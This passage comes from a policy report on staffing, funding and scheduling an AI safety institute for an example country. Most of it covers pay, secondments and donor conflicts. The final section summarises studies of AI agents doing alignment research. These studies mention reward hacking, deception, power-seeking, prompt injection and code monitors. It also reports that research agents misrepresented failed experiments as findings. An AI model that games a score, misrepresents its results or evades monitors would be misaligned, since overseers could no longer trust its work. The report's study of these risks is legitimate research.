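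NIST doesn't say in its announcement how many tests the taskforce has completed, so the taskforce's success is hard to judge. The example country could try the idea on a small scale by asking its defence laboratory, public health agency and electricity regulator to lend the institute one expert each for a day a week. It should put the days in a written agreement, because each expert's manager will often have more urgent work for her.

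### What a smaller institute can afford

Singapore's and Canada's institutes are closer to what most countries could build. Mahmood puts their total funding at $39 million and $36 million, spread over several years. Over five years, Canada's funding would come to $7.2 million a year. The example country wants 34 people for testing and research. At an average of $150,000 each, they would cost $5.1 million a year, leaving about $2.1 million for computing, travel and outside experts. That would pay for projects on open models, but not for much work that involves training large ones.

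A small institute also can't count on seeing models before release. It can offer its staff time at an institute that does see them, since the American centre's agreements with other countries, including Britain, provide for staff exchanges. Three months in London would give a tester from the example country practice on unreleased models and contacts she could call in an emergency. She should go after her first year of work and promise to return, since her hosts may want to hire her.

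### How the United Arab Emirates staffed its nuclear regulator

The United Arab Emirates decided in 2008 to explore nuclear power and created a regulator the following year. Few Emiratis could judge whether a reactor was safe, so the regulator hired senior experts from countries with established regulators and had them train young Emiratis. By September 2011 it had 128 staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team to review it that December.

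The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) judged the staff highly competent but called the high proportion of foreigners a vulnerability. The reviewers wanted targets for Emirati staff at every level, but thought replacing all the foreigners was "not a realistic or even desirable target". The table shows what happened afterwards. The numbers of Emiratis and foreigners are calculated from the reported shares.

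| Year | Staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not reported | 62% | – | – |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 159 | 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 184 | 64 |
| 2024 | 254 | 76% | 193 | 61 |

The 2016 figure comes from Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce*, the 2018 figure from Emirates 24/7, the 2022 figure from Lokmat Times' *Emiratis represent 74 per cent of FANR’s workforce* (2023), and the 2024 figure from Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*. The Emirati share rose by less than two percentage points a year, and about 15 years after the regulator opened, foreigners still made up a quarter of its staff. These shares include secretaries and accountants, so they don't show how many Emiratis held the senior technical posts that worried the IAEA.

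Several of the regulator's choices probably helped. It made mentoring part of the job of its senior foreign staff. With the nuclear company and a university, it supported 166 students at home and abroad. Each student then had to work for five years and could choose either the regulator or the company. The terms were comparable, so the company couldn't take the best graduates by paying more. In 2016 the regulator spent 25.2 million dirhams on education and training, about 9% of its total spending. It also trained 16 new engineering graduates in the daily work of its four technical departments.

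No one can tell which of these mattered most, because the Emirates did them all at once and had plenty of money. Nuclear regulation was also easier to import than AI regulation would be, because the regulator could hire from countries with long experience, borrow heavily from American and international rules, and buy about 18 years' worth of expert work from outside firms to review its first construction application. No country has AI regulators with that much experience, and an AI company abroad won't agree to match a small government's salaries. But the example country can at least set the same pay for similar work at its institute, regulator, ministries and universities.

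Counting staff by level, as the IAEA advises, would help the example country see that it still depends on foreigners to train newcomers. About six of the ten supervisors recruited abroad should still be there at the end of 2029. They would make up less than 7% of all specialists, so the country would look nearly self-sufficient, but they would be about 30% of its 20 or so supervisors. The country should offer these recruits five-year contracts, with a bonus for each trainee who later qualifies as a supervisor.

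### Pay exemptions, visas and shared posts

The example country can't pay every specialist a company salary, but it can make exceptions for the posts that limit its growth. Paying an extra $80,000 a year each would cost $7.2 million for all 90 specialists but only $1.6 million for the 20 supervisors among them. American agencies can already pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the personnel office, as long as total pay stays below $250,600. The personnel office can also allow "critical position pay" above that limit. Mahmood wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay scale, as the Pentagon already does with other experts.

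Faster hiring costs less than higher pay. American agencies have special permission until 2028 to hire technical AI staff without most of the usual procedures. Mahmood notes that the permission makes it easier to select candidates but doesn't attract them. The British institute asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, sets one or two skills tests and holds two to four interviews. A country could easily fit these steps into four weeks if it booked the interviewers before advertising the job.

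A visa can matter as much as salary to a foreign recruit. It should let her move between the institute, the regulator and a university, and it should let her partner work. If it ties her to one employer, she may have to leave the country when a project ends, and others there would lose the training she could have given them. The government should process the visa while the institute checks her references.

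Secondments bring in people who want to keep their old jobs. An American law lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and publicly funded research centres and share the cost with their employers. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of company engineers who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year. That maximum is almost two-thirds of a full-time post, using the earlier estimate of 200 working days a year. The reserve could work well for securing a hospital's computers, but an engineer whose employer sells AI models shouldn't test a competitor's model or help write the rules for her own company.

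Short stays suit some jobs better than others. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". If everyone stayed for two years, half the staff would leave each year, compared with the 15% the example country is planning for. Someone on a two-year tour could run an evaluation or build testing software. A supervisor should stay longer, because otherwise she would leave just as her trainees began to work alone.

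A return grant pays a citizen working abroad to come home. The example country could offer $90,000 in three equal payments, each due after a year of supervising trainees. Paying it all on arrival would reward people who left again quickly. Some recipients would have come back anyway, so the government should try the grant with a few people and ask them which other offers they turned down.

A post shared between the institute and a university suits people who would miss teaching or academic freedom. A professor might spend three days a week testing models and two with her students. The two employers need to agree on her total workload, or each may expect nearly a full week's work. Part-time roles can also preserve some of the knowledge of staff who leave. Leung became vice-chair of the British institute and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, and Irving said he would stay on as an adviser.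 The institute can keep asking them questions, though neither arrangement replaces a full-time leader.

### When specialists leave for AI companies

In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of Britain's public agency for high-risk research, ARIA, joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep his ARIA post. ARIA buys access to Anthropic's models. A government department had reviewed the two roles and agreed that Clifford would stay out of any business where they might conflict. Five days after joining Anthropic, he announced that he would leave ARIA, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. MPs had objected, and the Commons science committee had raised ARIA's governance with the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

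Clifford had written the government's AI plan and helped set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper, but Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that people who take such detailed knowledge to a company can weaken the government when it later wants to argue for caution. A similar problem can arise in testing. An evaluator may know the secret questions that an institute uses to check whether a model can help make a weapon. If she joins the developer and reveals them, even by accident, the company can train its model to pass. The institute then has to write new questions, and if that takes 40 working days, it loses a fifth of one employee's working year.

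The opposing view is that people who move spread useful knowledge. Many who built the British and American institutes, including Irving, Leung and Christiano, came from AI companies. Some people leave companies for public-interest work despite better offers. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels moved from Google DeepMind to METR and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI. Former officials can also keep training others. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a former member of the British institute who helped develop a course there that has reached more than 400 civil servants, and who now runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers. If someone from Australia's institute had been working at OpenAI in August 2026, she might have known whom to call about the Medicare breach.

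Both views have some truth for Britain, which has several large AI companies in London. A researcher who leaves the institute may still live nearby, advise her old colleagues and return in a few years. The example country would usually lose her to a company abroad. In its headcount model, raising attrition from 15% to 25% leaves it with 20 fewer specialists by the end of 2029, a far greater loss than a few friendly contacts at companies could make up for. It should count every departure to a company as a loss when it plans, but still make it easy for people to return.

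### Conflict-of-interest rules

Strict rules on owning shares can keep out the people a country needs. Company staff often own shares in their employer, and Mahmood says that many hesitate to join the American government because they would have to sell most of those shares, which can be hard to do quickly if the company is private. A new tester could keep her shares for a fixed period if she told the institute about them and worked only on other companies' models. A director can't avoid a major developer so easily, because she decides which models to test and how to spend the money. Before she starts, she should sell her shares or place them with a trustee instructed to sell them.

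Conflict-of-interest rules should give less weight to a recruit's past job than to a current interest in a company. According to press reports, the White House removed Burns after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was on bad terms with. A ban on hiring former AI company employees would also have excluded Christiano. The example country could instead bar a new recruit from working on her former employer's models for a year. This is easy to arrange with 15 people testing models, unless most of them come from the same company.

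Clifford's case shows the risk of relying on recusal for senior leaders. The example country should forbid the heads of its institute and regulator from working for any company that their organisation tests, regulates or buys from. It should also publish its reasons when it approves an outside job. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had to ask for the conflict-of-interest assessments after Clifford resigned, when they could no longer inform the decision.

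An institute employee who begins job talks with a company should tell her manager and stop working on that company's models the same day. The institute shouldn't punish her for disclosing the talks, or her colleagues will hide theirs. If she takes the job, a six-month wait before she starts would give the institute time to replace the tests she knows. The institute should require the wait only of people with sensitive knowledge and pay them during it, which would cost $60,000 for someone earning $120,000 a year. For a year after leaving, she shouldn't lobby her old office, but she could do technical work for the company once the wait ends. The institute could offer to take her back at the same grade within three years.

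## Paying for the programme

The example country's larger plan, with ten supervisors recruited abroad, would cost roughly $35 million to $67 million from 2027 to 2029. After that, keeping 90 specialists would cost $16 million to $29 million a year. A gift or a three-year grant can help start such a programme, but most of the money goes on salaries, which continue after the grant ends.

### The cost, line by line

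The plan trains 48 people in 2027, 45 in 2028 and 50 in 2029. Trainees finish in December, so those who qualify are first paid as specialists the following year. The country pays 30 specialists in 2027, 54 in 2028 and 73 in 2029. It has 92 at the end of 2029, but the salary bill doesn't cover all of them until 2030. These numbers don't account for people who leave partway through a year, so the estimate is slightly too high.

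| Yearly cost | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per trainee | $37,000 | $77,000 | CyberCorps graduate stipend; 12 months of the MATS stipend |
| Teaching, exams and research managers, per trainee | $10,000 | $20,000 | Assumption |
| Computing, per trainee or specialist | $12,000 | $48,000 | MATS budget for 12 weeks in summer 2026; the same monthly rate all year |
| Salary per specialist | $115,000 | $155,000 | £85,000 and £115,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute |
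| Pension, office and travel | 25% of salary | 40% of salary | Assumption |
| Extra pay per supervisor | $40,000 | $80,000 | Half and all of the supplement suggested earlier |
| Grant per recruit from abroad | $30,000, first year only | $30,000 in each of three years | One and three instalments of the return grant |

If a trainee already works for the government and keeps her salary, the first line pays for her temporary replacement. For 2027, that line comes to $1.8 million (48 × $37,000) in the low case and $3.7 million (48 × $77,000) in the high case. The next table gives the cost of every line, calculated the same way, in millions of dollars. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

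| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Each year after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees' pay | 1.8–3.7 | 1.7–3.5 | 1.9–3.9 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Teaching, exams and research managers | 0.5–1.0 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Computing | 0.9–3.7 | 1.2–4.8 | 1.5–5.9 | 1.4–5.4 |
| Specialists' salaries | 3.5–4.7 | 6.2–8.4 | 8.4–11.3 | 10.4–14.0 |
| Pensions, offices and travel | 0.9–1.9 | 1.6–3.3 | 2.1–4.5 | 2.6–5.6 |
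| Extra pay for supervisors | 0.6–1.3 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.7–1.4 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Grants to recruits from abroad | 0.3 | 0–0.3 | 0–0.3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8.4–16.5** | **11.7–22.3** | **15.0–28.3** | **16.2–28.8** |

The country already employs 20 of these specialists, so only about $26 million to $54 million of the three-year total is new money. Six scholarships at $60,000 each and three doctoral places at the British price of £100,000 each would add about $0.8 million to that, which the country should set aside in 2027.

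The last column assumes 90 specialists, 20 of them supervisors, and 23 trainees a year to replace people who leave. Although grants to recruits end and the number of training places falls by more than half, the country spends more each year than in 2029 because it now pays everyone it trained. Seven new doctoral students a year would add $0.9 million. If the finance ministry approves only the first three columns, the country may not be able to employ the people it has paid to train.

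Computing is the least certain item in the budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spends £66 million a year, or up to $880,000 for each of its 100 or more technical staff. The example country's high estimate is $320,000 per specialist. Part of AISI's spending goes to support staff and research grants, but a country that wants to train large models itself should still expect to spend more than the high estimate.

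### Where the money can come from

| Source | Speed | Reliability | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental budget | Weeks after approval, but up to a year's wait for the next budget | Good if parliament commits several years at once | High |
| Research council | Slow, because academics review proposals first | Good until the grant ends | High, if reviewers declare their interests |
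| Fees from regulated companies | None until a law is in force | Good while companies stay in the market | High, if the law sets the fee |
| Philanthropy | As little as two months | Depends on the donor's priorities and wealth | Depends on where the donor's wealth comes from |
| Company gifts | Often quick | Poor, because the company can stop giving | Low |
| Fund pooled between countries | Four to seven months in the British-led case | Depends on the country that runs it | Depends on who else contributes |

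Of these funding sources, only a departmental budget can pay for most of the posts from the first day. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts AISI's 2025 government funding at £240 million, enough for more than three and a half years at its current rate of spending. The American centre's budget stayed at $10 million for three years. Even a generous budget can leave gaps. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), Britain's autumn package had no dedicated money for the government's plan to build up trusted outside evaluators. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had itself asked for more money for AISI, so industry doesn't always object when taxpayers fund the testing of its products.

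Research councils are well suited to funding doctoral places and professorships. Academics choose which proposals to fund, which protects the work from the influence of ministers and companies. But they look for the best research, so a council may fund excellent work that trains nobody for the posts the country needs to fill.

Foundations can decide much faster. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It promised applicants a final decision within eight weeks. Most grants were between $100,000 and $2 million, so even a large one would cover less than a quarter of the example country's costs in its cheapest year.

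Donations for AI safety also depend increasingly on how AI companies are doing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Berger calls this a projection and has promised nothing. Stan worries that funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the companies' value. A scandal that made scrutiny more urgent could then reduce the money available for it.

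Companies often give goods or services instead of cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300 million from the government and companies for a new British laboratory. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that up to £200 million of that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as credits and access to their models. Credits can pay for a trainee's experiments but not her rent. They probably cost the company less than their listed price, and they encourage staff to learn that company's tools. Cash gifts tend to be smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a total of over $10 million for a fund that leading developers and philanthropies created in late 2023.

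### Charging the companies

Federal law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded work, through fees on the companies it regulates. In recent years the NRC has charged a little over $300 an hour to review an application or inspect a plant. It divides most of the remaining cost among licence holders as an annual fee. The hourly rate includes overheads, so applicants help pay for managers, buildings and staff training.

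A company can't use these fees to influence the NRC as a donor might use a gift, because it has to pay them regardless of what the NRC decides. Congress still sets the NRC's budget, so the agency can't enlarge itself by inspecting more. The fees have caused problems, though. As reactors closed, fewer companies remained to share the annual cost, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for operating reactors. Developers of new designs complained that hourly charges were a heavy burden on firms with nothing yet to sell, and a 2024 law lowered their rate.

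In the example country, testing one model takes 250 working days. At the salaries above, with pensions and offices included, a day of a specialist's work costs $720 to $1,085, so the fee for one test would be about $180,000 to $270,000. Twelve tests would raise $2.2 million to $3.3 million a year. An annual charge on companies covered by the AI law could raise another $2 million to $3 million for the 14 enforcement posts. Together, the test fees and the annual charge would pay for about a quarter of the yearly cost after 2029.

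A large developer would barely notice a $270,000 fee, but a start-up that sells one AI agent for hospitals might leave the country to avoid it. Basing fees on a company's worldwide revenue would solve this problem. The fees would still come too late to pay for the first trainees, since a country that passes its AI law in 2028 might collect nothing before 2029.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research worldwide. It started with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

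AISI judged the applications on the idea, its feasibility and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then had four weeks to help each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, publicly appealed for donors, writing that about 100 applications were very promising but the fund was £13–17 million short.

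New backers added £12 million to the fund's original £15 million. On 20 February 2026, UK ministers announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Australia's AI Safety Institute also joined. The fund now had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The public announcement came three months after AISI's 19 November target for telling applicants the result, though successful teams may have heard earlier.

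In February, AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026. In March, its *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect it. By 13 August, AISI had changed the notice in *The Alignment Project* to call a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" and mention other academic grants to come, but it gave no reason for the change.

Staff losses are one possible explanation. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who were on the AISI team that ran the fund, helped Irving found his new non-profit, Resolution, and other members of the team are joining them. The fund is hard to run without its staff, who spend four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant. AISI may also have lacked the money, since the first round needed a late rescue. AISI has confirmed neither explanation. Neither techUK nor CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists any new money for alignment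 grants in the October package.

A small country can save a lot of work by contributing to a fund like this, because the lead country finds the reviewers. But it can't base its training plans on the next round, since a university that hired someone in spring 2026 to prepare a summer bid would have found no round open.

### What project grants do for training

The fund drew experienced people from other fields into alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the results of training more predictable. People like them could become good alignment supervisors, and £450,000 is enough to employ a junior researcher for several years as well.

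However, AISI chose the projects for their research and didn't require them to train anyone. It also gave credit for the team's ability, which favours groups that already have experienced members. The grants went to eight countries, so a government that contributes may pay for supervisors who live abroad.

The payment terms are awkward for training too. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its progress. This also applies to its Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*. A big university can pay salaries while it waits, but a new training organisation with ten trainees on $37,000 a year would have to find about $31,000 for stipends each month before AISI paid.

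More project money may make supervisors scarcer. Resolution hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much the field can spend, and admit that they may worsen it by recruiting from the same pool. They don't currently plan to hire or develop researchers who need much mentoring. Without more training, bigger grants would mostly move the same experienced people between employers.

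The example country should therefore write supervision into its grants. A grant holder could take on two of the country's trainees for their 26-week extension, and the grant would pay for the time spent supervising them. The country should pay the trainees' stipends itself, in advance.

### When companies fund the work that judges them

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money in a fund run by AISI, the institute that tests OpenAI's models. The company says its gift does not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the gift, and AISI selects the projects. OpenAI also argues that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

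The timing supports the company's defence. OpenAI announced the gift five months after applications closed, so researchers couldn't have written their proposals to please it. But Anthropic had backed the fund from the start, as had Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

A second round would be more open to influence. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 average projects, and officials hoping for another gift might avoid funding a project that would embarrass the company, even if nobody at OpenAI asked them to. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because outsiders see only the projects that win.

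Some of the fund's advisers have outside interests. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. The government described the advisory board as leading the fund, but AISI said reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the advisers may have had no vote. AISI could clarify this by publishing who withdrew from which decision.

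Even a careful withdrawal may not satisfy parliament. MPs objected to Matt Clifford holding two jobs even though, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic said he had no part in ARIA's commercial talks with the company. ARIA and Anthropic also both back the Alignment Project.

Companies have more power over AISI through access to their models than through gifts. The government could replace OpenAI's gift, which equals about 8% of one year of AISI's budget, but it couldn't replace access to an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI said in a letter published in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Narayan,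 later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Rules about donations can't protect a tester that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, so the example country also needs a legal right to test.

In January 2026 Meta gave the British government $1 million for a year-long fellowship in which AI experts build open-source tools for public services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, runs the fellowship. Some fellows are working on software that uses pictures and video to help councils decide which roads to repair first. Others are building offline tools for defence and security staff.

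These fellows don't judge Meta's models, and the public can inspect open-source tools, so there is a reasonable case for accepting Meta's money. But a tool that runs offline needs a model the government can download, and Meta has released such models. A fellow could favour them because they are familiar, and the department that uses her tool might later buy related services. The government's announcement included no conflict-of-interest terms. The government should at least require fellows to try each tool with models from two developers and keep fellows out of decisions about buying from Meta. It could also have paid the $1 million itself, since that is only about 1% of AISI's yearly budget.

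The best way to protect a fund like the Alignment Project from donor influence is for companies to hand over several years' money before anyone chooses the research topics. The fund should publish how much each donor gives. The British announcements named every backer but gave an amount only for OpenAI, so the public can't work out the AI companies' combined share. The fund should limit that combined share, because a limit on each donor would still let several AI companies supply all the money. Researchers also need a contract that lets them publish without a donor's approval.

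Company gifts should not pay the people who test or regulate AI. The example country should at first cover all salaries and stipends from its departmental budget, then replace about a quarter of that money with fees once its AI law is in force. It can accept donations for teaching, and it can accept credits for trainees' practice if at least two companies provide them. If those gifts stopped in 2029, the finance ministry would have to find another $1.1 million to $3.4 million, but all trainees would keep their stipends and all specialists their posts.

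## Ordering the steps to the end of 2029 and testing whether they work

The finance ministry funds training one year at a time, but the training routes take from a few weeks to four years. If a country starts them all at once, it will already be too late for the slowest to meet the deadline.

### Lead times

| Route | Time until someone works alone | If it starts in 2027 | Latest start that counts by December 2029 |
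|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations course | Never, without supervised work afterwards | Ends in February | – |
| Three-month fellowship plus nine months of supervised work | 1 year | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| One-year alignment route | 1 year | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| Conversion of an engineer or official | 1 year | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| One-year master's, then a supervised year | 2 years | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2027 |
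| Two-year master's, then a supervised year | 3 years | Autumn 2030 | Autumn 2026 |
| Doctorate | 4 years | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2025 |

A doctoral student who starts in September 2027 finishes in September 2031, about 20 months after the end-of-2029 deadline. The reason to start a few anyway is that they could replace the ten supervisors recruited abroad. If those supervisors sign five-year contracts in January 2027, the contracts end in January 2032. At 15% annual attrition, four or five supervisors will still be there, and they could all leave that month. The first doctoral graduates would be ready four months earlier. If the country waited until 2029 to admit doctoral students, none would be ready until 2033.

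Taking on three doctoral students would leave the country with about three fewer specialists in 2029, assuming the students take courses in their first term and need a supervisor from January 2028. That lowers the projected total from 92 to 89, one short of the target. It is reasonable to accept this shortfall in order to have supervisors in 2032, but the government should tell parliament about the trade-off in advance.

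### A timetable by half-year

| Period | Posts and supervisors | One-year training | Universities | Specialists at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Ministry approves 24 posts; ten supervisors sign contracts | Institute selects trainees | – | 20 |
| January–June 2027 | Recruits arrive by the end of March | 48 trainees | Grants for researchers who switch fields; selection of six scholars and three doctoral students | 30 |
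| July–December 2027 | Ministry approves 19 posts for 2028 | Trainees' own projects, then exams | Scholars and doctoral students start | 54 |
| January–June 2028 | New specialists fill incident, security and enforcement posts | 45 trainees | First professor starts | – |
| July–December 2028 | Ministry approves 19 posts for 2029 | Exams; first follow-up of the 2027 trainees | Scholars begin their supervised year | 73 |
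| January–June 2029 | New specialists fill the first research posts | 50 trainees | University sets its next doctoral intake | – |
| July–December 2029 | Ministry sets the budget for 2030 | Exams; selection of only 23 trainees for 2030 | Scholars qualify | 92 |

In the first year, the country could train 18 people for alignment with six supervisors, 18 for security with another six, and 12 for policy with four. The supervisors don't all have to be there in January, because trainees start with a course that teaching staff can mostly run. The course lasts ten weeks for policy trainees, so their supervisors have until mid-March. Alignment supervisors have until the end of March, after a 12-week course, and security supervisors until late April, after a 16-week one.

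After that, a six-month delay lowers the total to about 82, almost as much as a year's delay would. A supervisor who arrives in July 2027 and starts a new group then can take only two groups through a full year by the end of 2029, the same number as if she arrived in January 2028. A country that has no signed contracts by January should start with the 18 trainees its own supervisors can manage.

### If the budget halves

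The plan needs $26 million to $54 million of new money over three years. With half that money, the country could recruit two or three supervisors instead of ten, and would have about 55 specialists at the end of 2029, according to the headcount model. Each supervisor recruited costs $1.8 million to $3.5 million, including her trainees' training and later salaries, and adds nearly five specialists.

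The country would then have to cut 35 of its 90 posts, starting with the 19 research posts. Replacing the night desk for incident reports with an on-call duty officer would save about five more, and testing six models a year instead of 12 would save seven or eight. Hospitals and tax offices could pay outside evaluators for some of the checks on their own systems, which would save the last few posts. The country should also cut the scholarships, since they produce few specialists before 2030, but keep the three doctoral places, which cost only about $400,000 in total.

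A cut in 2028 is harder to handle because by then most of the money goes on salaries. Cancelling all training that year would save only about a quarter of the budget. The government should still give posts to the people it has begun to train, and shrink the programme by admitting fewer trainees and not replacing everyone who leaves.

### Specialising and sharing with neighbours

A country with six supervisors has about two in each field, and loses half its capacity in a field when one leaves. Three such neighbours could each train specialists in one field for all three countries. They would still have 18 supervisors and 54 places, but a field would lose only one sixth of its supervisors when one left. Each country would also have examiners from outside the trainee's institute, which is hard to arrange when everyone in the field works in the same building.

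The trainee's government should pay her and keep a post for her, and the host should promise not to hire her for three years. The agreement also has to run until the final group finishes, or an election in one country could leave another's trainees without teachers. Policy trainees can share the ten-week course but need a placement at home, because the law and civil service they will work with differ from the host country's.

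A very small country might employ eight people. Three could handle security and incidents, three could write and enforce rules, and two could read other countries' test reports. Even without training any alignment researchers, it could offer the international network something useful, such as tests in its own language, in exchange for results it can't produce itself.

### What AI can already do in alignment research

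If AI systems learn to do this work before 2030, the country may be training people for jobs that no longer exist. The best evidence that this could happen to part of alignment research comes from an Anthropic study published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models:

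- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a scoring rule (reward hacking)
- answering confidently when unsure

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and had its code checked by a monitor, another AI model. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

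Share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting a test. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

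The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Their top methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, less than two weeks of a trainee's pay.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six humans closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

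The humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It is harder to dismiss the finding that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Anthropic's earlier experiment shows why a good score may not be enough. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on small models, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the agents' method did not significantly improve a production model. Results with a larger model were better in the August study. Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on a behavioural audit, close to the released version's 72%, but the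 agent had been working to improve the model's score on that same audit.

### Where the agents failed

Agents using the same model, Opus 4.8, did badly when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

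They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failure as a finding. One agent tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

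The researchers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample, although a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Still, supervisors correct these mistakes in trainees, as in the lie-detection project.

It would be risky to assume that such judgement will stay beyond AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments, with a separate AI writing all the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it matched the scores of the best human expert, who used 2.25 times as much computing time (95% range 1.16 to 4.29). For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, and the researchers chose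 tasks with quick, clear results.

Alignment often lacks such results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss. The agents may also share weights and training data, so ten studies that agree may all contain the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has an interest in human testers, but their argument doesn't depend on agents deliberately deceiving anyone.

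### How far the forecasts differ

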